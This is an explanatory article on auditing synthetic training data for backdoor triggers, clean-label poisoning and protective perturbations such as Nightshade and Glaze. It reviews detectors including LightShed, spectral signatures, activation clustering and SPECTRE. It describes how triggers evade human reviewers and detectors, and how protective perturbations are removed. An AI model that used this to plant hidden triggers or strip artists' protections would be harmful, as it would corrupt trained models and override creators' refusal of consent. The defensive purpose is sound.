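# Auditing Synthetic Image, Audio and Video Training Data

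## What an audit before training looks for

An auditor of synthetic training data examines images, audio or video generated by one AI model before another model is trained on them. The auditor checks whether the files would teach the new model anything its trainer does not intend. Someone may have planted it deliberately, or it may be a by-product of how the files were made. Most of the research covers image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and far less covers audio and video.

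### Files as numbers

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A sound recording is a sequence of numbers, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant, and speech models commonly work with 16,000 of these samples a second. Video is a sequence of still images, often 25 or 30 a second, usually with a soundtrack.

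A perturbation is a small change to the numbers that encode an image, audio clip or video. If a pixel's red value goes from 140 to 142, nobody will see the difference. But a neural network computes with all the numbers together, so many tiny changes that follow one pattern can add up to a signal it responds to.

A generator is a model that produces synthetic images, audio or video. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to leave a picture that fits a written description. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, give the usual reasons for training on generated images: they cost less to collect and label, and they fill gaps where real ones are scarce, as in medicine. A typical user prompts a ready-made generator with the names of the categories, throws out the poor images and mixes the rest with real ones. Synthetic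 images can make up most of the training set. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, made four generated images for every real one in their main experiments.

### Four things that can be wrong

Deliberate perturbations are changes someone makes to a file so that a model will learn badly from it. The motive is often protective. The best-known example is Nightshade, a program artists use to alter their pictures so that image generators mislearn from them. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a similar method for portrait photographs, meant to stop a generator from learning a person's face. Pictures like these can end up in any collection that mixes generated images with images from the web.

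A backdoor trigger has a narrower effect. It adds one hidden response, which appears only when the input contains the trigger, and doesn't change the model's ordinary performance.

Style artefacts are unintended regularities in a generator's output, such as a yellowish cast or skin texture too smooth to be real. A model trained on that output may learn them as if they were features of the real world. They may also make auditing harder. Xiang and colleagues argue that the unavoidable flaws of generated images make triggers harder to pick out, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

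Finally, a model can take on a trait of the model that generated its training data even when no single example shows the trait, so an auditor may find no bad file to remove.

A method that finds one of these will often miss the others. A search for outliers can find a trigger in one file out of a thousand, but it cannot detect a colour cast that every file shares.

### Backdoors, with and without a wrong label

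NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor poisoning to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and an attacker pastes a white square into the corner of 100 dog pictures and relabels them "cat". These are the poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is 1%. Every training picture with the square is labelled "cat", so the model learns the square as a shortcut to that label. It still sorts ordinary photographs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. If the attacker then adds the square to 200 new dog pictures and the model labels 190 of them "cat", the attack success rate is 95%.

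This is dirty-label poisoning, and a person who looks at the picture and the label together can easily spot it, because they will see a dog marked "cat". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the pattern only on pictures of cats and leaves the label alone, but the model may still learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a cat. According to NIST, this typically takes more poisoned examples, but it is the more realistic threat because the attacker needs no control over the labels. It is also the form to expect in synthetic data, where the label is normally the category in the prompt. As Lu and colleagues point out, a generator that drew dogs when asked for cats would be easy to notice.

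Published detection results mostly concern dirty-label attacks, which are easier to detect. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority of the defences had been tested only against these attacks. Over 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

A model learns a backdoor such as "white square means cat" the same way it learns "whiskers mean cat". NIST reports a formal result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, for instance that poisoned examples are rare or that the trigger is the strongest feature in the set, and may miss an attack that breaks that assumption.

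### Why looking and listening fail

At two seconds an image, checking a million images would take one person 23 days without a break, or about 70 working days of eight hours. Checking a thousand hours of speech would take even longer, because a listener has to hear it in real time.

Spot checks are also likely to miss poisoned samples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough for CLIP, a method of training on pictures together with their captions, compared with 1% to 10% for ordinary classifiers. In a million images, 0.01% is 100 images, so an auditor who inspects a random thousand has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing even one of them.

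Human reviewers can usually recognise early triggers but often miss later ones. In *WaNet* (2021), 40 people judged whether pictures of traffic signs were genuine. Older kinds of trigger fooled them on at most 7.7% of the images, but the paper's own, subtler trigger fooled them on 38.6% of the altered pictures, where random guessing would give 50%. In a harder test on generated images, Xiang and colleagues told 20 people what triggers tend to look like and showed them groups of five images, one of which was poisoned. The participants picked the wrong image 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

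Stronger changes to an image are much easier to see. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, 26 volunteers saw an original photograph next to its altered version and had to identify the altered one or say the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time when colour values changed by at most 4 steps out of 255, 60.8% at 8 steps and 88.3% at 16. The paper treats 35% as chance level for three options. That is a little generous, because a volunteer who saw no difference would choose "the same" and be counted wrong, so some of the 35% may be real detection. However, the volunteers could compare each altered image with its original, which an auditor can rarely do.

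For speech, *GhostWord* (2026) played 50 poisoned recordings to 20 listeners and asked them to pick the altered word from three candidates or answer "none". They were right 42.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and over 1,000 answers the gap is too wide to be luck, so the listeners evidently heard something, though the paper calls the result only modestly above chance. Still, more than half the answers were wrong, and an auditor has no shortlist of three words. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used ultrasonic triggers, which no listener can hear, and its attack succeeded every time with less than 1% of the data poisoned.

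Most of these tests are small and were run by the people who designed the trigger, who had an interest in it going unnoticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for altering images unnoticed on 346 participants, and people could perceive the changes made by all six. The images were meant to fool a finished model and had larger changes of colour and content than the perturbations above, so the result does not carry over directly. It does mean that "imperceptible" in a paper's title is a claim to check. Even if people can see the changes, looking for them in a million images would take a long time at two seconds each.

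### Scoring a detector

An automatic detector scores each file by how suspicious it is and flags those that score above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of bad files it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good files it flags.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) measured how many poisoned images several detectors found and how many good ones they wrongly flagged. One detector, activation clustering, groups training examples by their representations, the lists of numbers a network's inner layers produce for an input. It found 71.92% of the poisoned images when the trigger was a patch, and wrongly flagged 5.61% of the good ones. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the picture, it found none of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 6.86% of the good ones.

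When bad files are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag far more good files than bad ones. Suppose a million images include 100 poisoned ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 poisoned images but also flags about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged images is bad. Losing the good files may be tolerable if they are synthetic images, since the generator can make another 10,000, but it may not be if they are scarce recordings of a language with few speakers.

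Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad file scores above a randomly chosen good one. If two bad files score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad file scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

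A high AUC can mislead. Suppose each of the 100 poisoned images scores above 99% of the good images and below the other 1%. The AUC is 99%, but an auditor who works down the list from the highest score will go through almost 10,000 good images before reaching the first poisoned one.

### Where a check can take place

Checking the files themselves takes the least effort. A program can look for odd frequencies, duplicates or mismatched captions, and most of these checks need no trained model. An ultrasonic trigger, which people can't hear, should be visible in a plot of the recording's frequencies if the file format keeps frequencies that high. But simple statistics can miss a careful attack. *GhostWord* compared how often the 100 most common words occurred in the transcripts before and after poisoning and found no notable difference.

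Many detectors therefore work on the representations of a probe model, a model trained only to examine the data. The classic method, spectral signatures, looks for examples whose representations lie far out along one direction.

A compromised generator can put the same trigger into every picture of a category, so an auditor can also examine the generator. This requires access to it, but someone who buys a finished dataset may not even know which generator produced it.

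The remaining option is to test the finished model. A defender can, for example, search for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into one category, and treat it as a likely trigger if it is unusually easy to find. NIST notes that reconstructing a trigger this way generally assumes a fixed pattern, and the triggers of Xiang and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse, a well-known test of this type, on all three datasets tried. By this stage the trainer has also paid for the training.

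Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of defences work after training and 33% during it, while those that work before training, together with mixed approaches, make up less than 5%. Their experiments suggest that the neglected defences before training can be useful. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, the only defence that removed backdoors and kept the model accurate was Metasift, which filters data before training. But when Metasift reduced the success of an attack using a clean-label trigger on a smaller dataset, the model lost nearly all its accuracy.

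Audits "before training" often involve training a model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts the inspection of examples through learned representations as a pre-training defence, whereas Abad and colleagues list spectral signatures among the defences that work during training. The second classification is closer to what happens because, as *Secure Transfer Learning* observes, almost all poison detectors first train a whole network from scratch on the suspect dataset and only then look for the examples that stand out. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) makes deliberate use of this training. Its method trains on all the suspect data, takes the half with the lowest value of a particular training error as its first suspects, and then, over several rounds, builds a model that is backdoored as strongly as possible to detect poisoned examples.

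So the audit requires training at least one extra model, which must never go into use. Cutting back on that training is risky. The poor rates for activation clustering above come from training only the last layers of a ready-made network. When *Secure Transfer Learning* trained the whole network on the poisoned data, a clear boundary appeared between poisoned and clean examples, but it blurred or vanished when only the last layers were trained. Quoted running times can leave out the training of the extra model. Huang and colleagues can clean a dataset of millions of captioned images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but the search uses representations from a CLIP model that has already been trained.

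## Finding Nightshade and Glaze in images

Nightshade and Glaze are programs that artists run on their pictures before posting them online. Anyone can download them, so auditors can make as many altered pictures as they like and compare each one with its clean original. An auditor who trains a probe model on suspect data has no such pairs to compare and can only hope that the bad examples will stand out.

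The SAND Lab at the University of Chicago makes both Nightshade and Glaze. By June 2025, people had downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times in total, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). That figure doesn't show how many images people have altered with them.

### What the programs do to a picture

Glaze protects against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator (trains a ready-made one a little further) on an artist's pictures, then uses it to make new pictures in the artist's style. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, explains why altering each picture to move its whole representation inside the generator far from the original is too weak a defence. A generator has to be able to redraw a picture from its representation, so the representation holds objects, positions and colours as well as style, and moving all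 of that takes a change large enough for people to notice. Two older programs, which hide faces from recognition systems by moving representations in this way, gave artists little protection even when the changes were plain to see.

Glaze therefore moves only the style. It picks a target style at random from those that are moderately far from the artist's own. A style-transfer model then redraws the artwork in that style, so that a pencil drawing of a mountain range might become an oil painting of the same mountains in the manner of Van Gogh. Finally, the program searches for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

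minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the artwork, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the artwork redrawn in that style. Φ is the feature extractor, the part of the generator that turns a picture into its representation, and Dist is the distance between two representations. The limit p caps how different the altered picture may look, measured on a scale meant to follow human judgement. Since the artwork and the redrawn version show the same scene, most of the distance between them comes from style, so the search concentrates the small change that p allows on style. The search takes 500 steps, which is a little over a minute per picture on a graphics card.

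A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures learns a blend of the two styles. In the designers' own tests, over 93% of the artists surveyed thought the protection was effective.

Nightshade attacks a concept instead of a style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes the program as taking a picture of, say, a dog and generating a picture of something else, such as a cat. Nightshade then alters the dog picture until its representation is close to the cat's, again under a limit on visible change. In the formula above, the cat picture takes the place of Ω(x, T). People still see a dog and the caption still reads "dog", so this is clean-label poisoning. The attack needs no trigger, so a generator trained on enough of these pictures gets dogs wrong whenever anyone asks for one.

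In results published in 2024, tens of altered pictures could noticeably shift what an image generator had learned for a word, because even a very large collection holds relatively few pictures of most things. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" harmed "wolf" and "puppy". These results are for the generators of that time.

### Checks that the altered pictures pass

Nightshade's designers first tried a cruder attack that paired a word with pictures of a different thing. This worked on SDXL, then the newest version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it needed too many pictures and was easy to filter out. An auditor can catch such pairs by having a captioning model describe each picture and comparing that description with the supplied caption.

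By its designers' account, Nightshade gets past both this check and human inspection. A captioning model describes roughly what a person would see, and the perturbation barely changes that. Glaze's designers also found that a captioning model described protected artworks correctly, and they used those captions to train the mimic's model. Martin and colleagues note that recognition models still identify the object in a Nightshade picture, even though generators trained on such pictures produce badly degraded images.

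Comparing images with their captions takes little effort and is worth doing for other reasons, but it barely helps detect the use of Nightshade or Glaze. An auditor has to look for the perturbation itself.

### How LightShed finds the perturbation

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference that August, describes a detector for images treated with Nightshade or Glaze. To produce examples, the researchers ran the public programs on clean pictures and kept both versions of each. Subtracting one version from the other gives the exact perturbation at each pixel. The perturbation varies with the picture, but as Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, "it's still the same process that is applied", and a network can learn the regularities that the process leaves behind.

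LightShed's network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a shorter description, and its decoder builds an image from that description. Most autoencoders are trained to reproduce the original image, but LightShed's is trained to reproduce only the perturbation, so its correct output for a clean image is blank.

When an auditor later feeds in a suspect picture, there is no original to compare it with, and the network's output is an estimate of what someone added. LightShed then has to decide whether that estimate is blank enough. It does so by computing the Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the values in the estimate are:

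H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels that have the value i. A completely blank estimate has an entropy of zero. If 99% of the pixels are blank and the remaining 1% all share one other value, the entropy is about 0.08. LightShed flags a picture when the entropy exceeds roughly 0.07, so if it measures entropy in this way, marks on about one pixel in a hundred are enough.

The detector looks for high entropy, although the perturbations are often called "low-entropy". Their entropy is low compared with that of the images they sit in, which makes them easy to learn, but higher than that of a blank image. The rule would not flag a uniform colour cast, even if the network reconstructed it perfectly, because entropy measures variety rather than size. An estimate with the same value at every pixel has zero entropy, however large that value is.

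LightShed can also subtract the estimated perturbation from the picture, which leaves a cleaned version that a generator can learn from normally. An auditor who only wants to know which pictures have been altered can skip this step.

Foerster and colleagues report that their detector had a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100% on Nightshade, meaning it missed about two in every 10,000 altered images and flagged no clean ones. Announcements from the University of Cambridge and TU Darmstadt call the 99.98% figure "accuracy", but it covers only the altered images.

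The false positive rate matters more to an auditor because most pictures in a collection are clean. Its reliability depends on the number and kind of clean pictures in the test. If a detector flags none of 1,000 clean pictures, its real false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean flagging 3,000 of every million clean pictures.

### Why such a faint change can be found

Martin and colleagues wanted to explain why LightShed works. They took nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: one clean, one treated with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade and then Glaze. They ran all 36 through LightShed and recorded what happened in its inner layers.

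The researchers then plotted the representations on a flat map that places similar ones close together. The points grouped by content, so all four versions of a drawing of a room, for example, lay near each other and apart from the other eight pictures. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were separate, while the Glaze version overlapped with the version that had received both treatments. Each group has only four points, so the evidence for this finer pattern is that it recurred across the nine pictures, and the researchers judged it largely by eye.

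So an altered picture stays close to its original and shifts only slightly, in a way typical of the tool. Martin and colleagues conclude that the tools deform a picture's representation without displacing its meaning. But they examined LightShed's representations, not those of a generator, where Nightshade is designed to displace the meaning. Their conclusion holds for the detector but may not hold for the model that Nightshade is meant to harm.

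The finding is still useful for detection. Pictures of a dog and a room differ much more than clean and altered pictures of a dog, so a general search for unusual pictures would mostly pick up differences in subject. LightShed has learned to respond to the alterations. Its response to the altered pictures was strongest in the middle of the encoder, especially the third layer, where a few channels (separate filters within a layer) reacted strongly. The deeper layers hardly reacted.

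Martin and colleagues also examined the perturbations without LightShed, using 42 other pictures, half of them digital illustrations and half 3D renderings. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Broad, low-frequency waves make up shading, and fine, high-frequency waves make up edges and texture. For each picture, they calculated the difference in each wave's strength before and after treatment.

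Glaze and Nightshade changed the frequencies and directions that were already strong in the picture, whereas random noise would have raised all of them more or less evenly. A rendering of a hand, for example, had a star-shaped spectrum that followed the directions of its shading, and Glaze's changes lay along the same star. Averaged over all directions, Glaze raised the spectrum smoothly, while Nightshade raised the low frequencies more and had a sharper peak at the highest frequencies. Using both programs together changed the spectrum most.

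The low-frequency results are hard to reconcile. For a shaded cube, the difference maps show both programs weakening the lowest frequencies, but the averaged curves for the same cube show both programs strengthening them. Building a detector on that part of the spectrum would be unwise until someone resolves the discrepancy.

These frequency comparisons all used the clean original, which an auditor doesn't have. In the altered file alone, a perturbation that follows the picture's own directions looks like slightly more of the same picture. This helps explain why people overlook it and suggests that a plot of frequencies would not be enough to find it. A network trained on thousands of pairs of clean and altered images, however, can learn how much fine texture a shaded cube should have.

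### What LightShed flags and what it lets through

Martin and colleagues built artificial perturbations to find out which properties make a perturbation detectable. They applied six kinds of noise to a single clean picture, each through six mask patterns at eight strengths. The six kinds included noise extracted from pictures treated with Glaze and Nightshade. This gave 288 test images, 48 for each kind of noise.

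| Noise added to the picture | Average entropy of LightShed's estimate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Random noise, enlarged two times | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged four times | 0.002 | 0% |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |

The table's percentages for LightShed must come from the study's 288 artificial images, in which a mask had hidden or weakened part of the noise, so they are not detection rates for pictures as an artist would post them. Every percentage is a whole number of images out of 48, including 24 for Glaze, 45 for Nightshade and 48 for both. The six rows add up to 174 flagged images, and so do the study's separate breakdowns by mask and by strength. Martin and colleagues discuss the last three rows as if they described ordinary protected pictures, but the table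 does not show that LightShed finds only half of all pictures protected with Glaze.

Another reason to doubt the Glaze row is that the study elsewhere describes Glaze noise as having an entropy of about 2.4 and being detected nearly every time, but the table lists the entropy near 2.4 under plain random noise. The two labels may have been swapped, although a detection rate of 77.1% is not "nearly every time" either.

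LightShed flagged at least half of the images that had only random noise added. These were false positives, since nobody had poisoned the images. They all used the same base picture, and the noise may have been stronger than any in an ordinary photograph. Still, a true negative rate of 100% on clean pictures doesn't guarantee the same rate on grainy ones, so an auditor with many scanned film or night photographs should test the detector on some of those first.

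Detection also varied with the strength of the noise. LightShed flagged 11 of 36 images at the faintest setting, 26 in the middle of the range, and 24 at the two strongest settings. Martin and colleagues attribute the drop at the strongest settings to heavy noise looking like artistic texture, but a difference of two images could just as well be chance.

### When the auditor does not have the tool

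LightShed's method needs the program that made the perturbation, because the network learns from pairs of clean and altered pictures made with that program. LightShed's project page likewise describes the detector as identifying pictures altered with "known poisoning techniques". But someone who poisons a dataset on purpose has no reason to publish the program they used.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise the work of different tools and an auditor does not have to run a separate detector for each. But recognising several known tools with one model is easier than recognising an unknown one. Glaze and Nightshade are also similar tools. The same laboratory made them, and both push a picture's representation towards that of another picture while limiting the visible change, so a detector does not have to generalise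 very far to handle both.

When the random noise was enlarged to four times its original size, which makes its grain coarser, LightShed flagged none of the 48 images. Martin and colleagues explain that the detector was trained on perturbations like those of Glaze and Nightshade, and that this noise lies outside what it learned. LightShed did flag plain random noise, which was equally harmless, so harmlessness can hardly explain why it missed the enlarged noise. It responds to patterns that resemble the ones it was trained on, and could therefore also miss a harmful pattern that did not resemble them.

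If the supplier can produce the unaltered originals of even a few hundred files, an auditor in this position can subtract them to reveal what was added, then use those pairs to train a detector for the rest. An auditor with a good guess at the general method can also write their own version of it and train on that, although the imitation may not be close enough. There may also be a limit to how well a private tool can hide its changes. According to Fast Company Middle East, perturbations would have to be far more random to defeat a detector like LightShed, and that could make the picture unrecognisable to people. This constrains an artist, who needs the picture to look good, more than it constrains someone slipping a few hundred files into a collection that nobody will look at.

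Trainers may be able to remove the perturbations without first detecting them. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image generators with instructions as simple as "Denoise this image". This removed the perturbations of six protection schemes without any knowledge of how they worked. On pictures protected with Mist, another program against style mimicry, people judged the results significantly better than LightShed's. A trainer could treat a whole collection this way without learning which pictures had been altered, but every picture, including the clean ones, would become the output of a generator and might pick up its artefacts.

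Pleimling and colleagues also tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive this treatment. They think the most promising place to hide one is in the low frequencies, the broad and gradual changes across a picture. The coarse noise that LightShed never flagged is also low-frequency. One experiment tested removal and the other detection, and neither tested a harmful low-frequency perturbation against LightShed. But if a successor to Nightshade or a private attack does get past today's detectors, the low frequencies are a likely place for it.

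### The artists' side

Artists use what auditors call poison to refuse consent. In the survey for the Glaze paper, many artists were less troubled by AI art than by companies taking their work without permission or payment. One said they would have no problem with AI art if artists were asked and paid. A detector like LightShed weakens one of the few ways artists can enforce their refusal, and companies that want to ignore that refusal can use the detector too.

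Foerster and colleagues say they built LightShed to show artists that the protection is weaker than they may think, and to encourage better tools. They told the tools' makers about the weaknesses, and they release the code only on request and for research. A company auditing its own training data may therefore have to rebuild the detector from the published description.

The makers of Glaze and Nightshade reply that they offer deterrence and never promised permanent protection. LightShed does not refute that. Someone still has to produce the pairs, train the network and run it over every picture, and a trainer who skips this will still suffer the effects. The expense can be high enough to matter, and Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o, the only commercial model in their tests, on only some of their pictures because of its price. But LightShed needs training only once for each tool, and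 then each picture takes a single pass through the network, so the deterrent is weakest against a company that trains on millions of images.

After other researchers showed that adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with a generator could remove Glaze's perturbation, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to such attacks. The team also pointed out that this treatment lowers the picture's quality. *GLEAN* (2024) described a removal program trained on the output of version 2.1, with results it calls promising. Any public update can be attacked this way, because anyone can download it, make new pairs with it and retrain. The version on Glaze's website in November 2026 was 2.2, and its announcement mentions support for newer graphics cards but no change to the perturbation.

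An auditor needs to update the detector for each new release of Nightshade or Glaze, since one trained on old versions may miss a new one. The auditor can then either clean the pictures it finds with LightShed, so that a generator can learn from them, or leave them out. Leaving them out protects the model just as well, and a picture that carries Nightshade or Glaze very probably belongs to someone who did not want it used for training.

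## Spectral signatures and the limits of outlier detection

An auditor looking for a secret backdoor trigger has only the suspect files to work with, and no public program like Nightshade to train a detector on. Most filters for this situation derive from spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The auditor trains a probe model on the suspect data and looks within each class for a small group of examples that the model represents differently from the rest.

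### The algorithm for one class

In the earlier example, an attacker labels dog pictures with a white square as "cat". Only the square distinguishes them from ordinary dog pictures, so training strengthens the probe model's response to it. In the later layers, the representations of pictures with the square are all shifted in the same direction, away from those of real cats. But in the raw pixels, the square makes far less difference than the ordinary variation between cat pictures. When Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

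The procedure for the class "cat" is as follows:

1. Train a probe model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Collect the representation R(x) of every example labelled "cat" from one of the later layers.
3. Compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along v.
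6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the auditor expects.

The auditor repeats steps 2 to 6 for every other class, then trains a fresh model on what remains.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two so that the calculation can be done by hand. Ten pictures are labelled "cat". Eight are real cats, with two pictures at each of the points (0, 2), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 4). The other two are poisoned pictures of dogs, at (6, 2) and (6, 4). The average of all ten is (2, 3). Subtracting this average from each point makes the first number −2 for four cats, 0 for the other four and 4 for both dogs. The second number becomes 1 or −1 for every picture.

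The average square of the first number is (4 × 4 + 4 × 0 + 2 × 16) / 10 = 4.8, and that of the second is 1. The two numbers are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variation is the first number, v = (1, 0). Each dog scores 16, four cats score 4 and the other four score 0. An auditor who expects at most two poisoned pictures removes the three with the highest scores, which are both dogs and one of the cats that score 4.

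### The original results

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. With 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate before filtering ranged from 74.2% to 99.8% on their main network.

The filter usually removed all the poisoned images or all but a few. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A model trained only on clean data made the same mistake on 1.2% of the test images. The filter also worked on a more varied class, "pets", which combined cats and dogs. It removed every poisoned car added to that class in all eight settings.

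Filtering by spectral signatures removes many good images. An auditor who allows for 250 poisoned images per class, without knowing which class is the target, removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are good.

These results were impressive in 2018, but they come from tiny images with wrong labels.

### The minority assumption

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if

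‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε, with 0 < ε < ½

Here μ_D is the average representation of the clean examples in the class, μ_W is that of the poisoned ones, and the left-hand side is the squared distance between them. The variance of either group in any direction is at most σ², and ε is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. When the condition holds, there is a cut-off along v such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it.

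The proof uses the fact that mixing two separated groups adds variation along the line between their averages, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between them. In the worked example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, out of a total of 4.8. If the added variation is large enough, the direction v has to point roughly along that line. Rarer poisons add less variation, so the condition requires a larger distance, about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the worked example narrowly fails it, with a squared distance of 25 instead of the required 30.

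The requirement that ε be below one half matters more. The average of the whole class lies between the clean and poisoned averages, at ε times the gap from the clean one and (1 − ε) times the gap from the poisoned one. Poisoned examples therefore score higher only while they are a minority. With eight cats and eight poisoned dogs in the example, the average of the first number moves to 3.5. All the dogs then score 6.25, four cats score 12.25 and four score 2.25, so the AUC is 50%. Beyond one half, the filter tends to remove clean examples, and if a generator has put the trigger into every picture of a class, there are no clean ones to compare with.

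Mislabelled images can fill half of a class while making up only a small part of the dataset. If they make up a share p of the dataset and the target class originally made up a share q, they account for p / (q + p) of that class after poisoning. In CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the dataset is enough to fill half of the target class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 0.1% is enough.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested this case on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, while spectral signatures had an AUC of 54.5%. Tamang calls the failure unexplained, but the geometry predicts that clean and poisoned images will have tied scores at this poisoning rate.

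At lower rates the AUC was 93.4% (with 1% of the dataset poisoned) and 81.1% (with 5%). Much of the decline as the rate rises comes from the scoring. Tamang replaces each score with its rank within the class and then compares images across all classes, so the top-ranked images of the nine clean classes lower the AUC. A perfect ranking within the target class would give about 96% at the 1% rate, 85% at 5% and 78% at 10%. For the chest X-rays in the same study, the highest possible AUCs at those rates are 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0%, and the method scored 98.6%, 94.0% and 89.4%. It therefore ranked the poisoned X-rays almost perfectly within their class, where they were never more than 28% of the images.

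### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering splits each class's examples into two groups instead of ranking them along one direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) takes each example's representation from the last hidden layer and compresses it to ten numbers. It then runs k-means with two centres, which assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats.

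K-means always returns two clusters, even for a perfectly clean class, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Relabelling.** Train a new model without one cluster and let it classify the images left out. Poisoned dogs should come out as dogs.
- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst in their experiments, while a poisoned class has one cluster about as large as the poisoned share.
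- **Fit.** A measure called the silhouette score shows how well two clusters describe the class. It was the least reliable test, since some poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones.

The recommended repair is to relabel the removed images. In six classes of handwritten digits, the new model classified 90% to 98% of them as the digit they really showed. But the test depends on wrong labels. A clean-label poison in the class "cat" is a picture of a cat, so a new model should classify it as a cat, and the cluster would pass the test. This is a serious weakness for synthetic images, because their labels normally match what they show.

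In the original tests, clustering separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. However, the method relies on cluster size, so it again assumes that poisoned examples are a minority. Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. When half the class was poisoned, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so an auditor should repeat the probe training before trusting that flagged images are poisoned.

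*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) keeps the scores but measures distance differently, because the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose the second number in the worked example were −2 or 8 instead of 2 or 4. It would then vary more than the first, v would become (0, 1), and all ten pictures would score 25.

SPECTRE corrects for this by first reducing the representations to fewer dimensions, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers vary together. It then estimates the average and spread of the clean examples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a minority of odd points. It uses these estimates to rescale the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, dividing the second number by 5 makes the dogs stand out again. Finally, the score combines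 several directions in case the poison is spread across more than one, and gives more weight to the directions with the most remaining variation.

SPECTRE did much better than spectral signatures when few images were poisoned. With 250 poisoned images, each marked by a single pixel, spectral signatures lowered the attack success rate only from 89.0% to 88.0%, while SPECTRE lowered it to 0.1%. With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures raised the success rate from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. SPECTRE also found all 125 poisoned images in each of three clean-label tests, where spectral signatures found 1, 0 and 28. But SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned, and its robust statistics work only if most examples are clean.

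### Software

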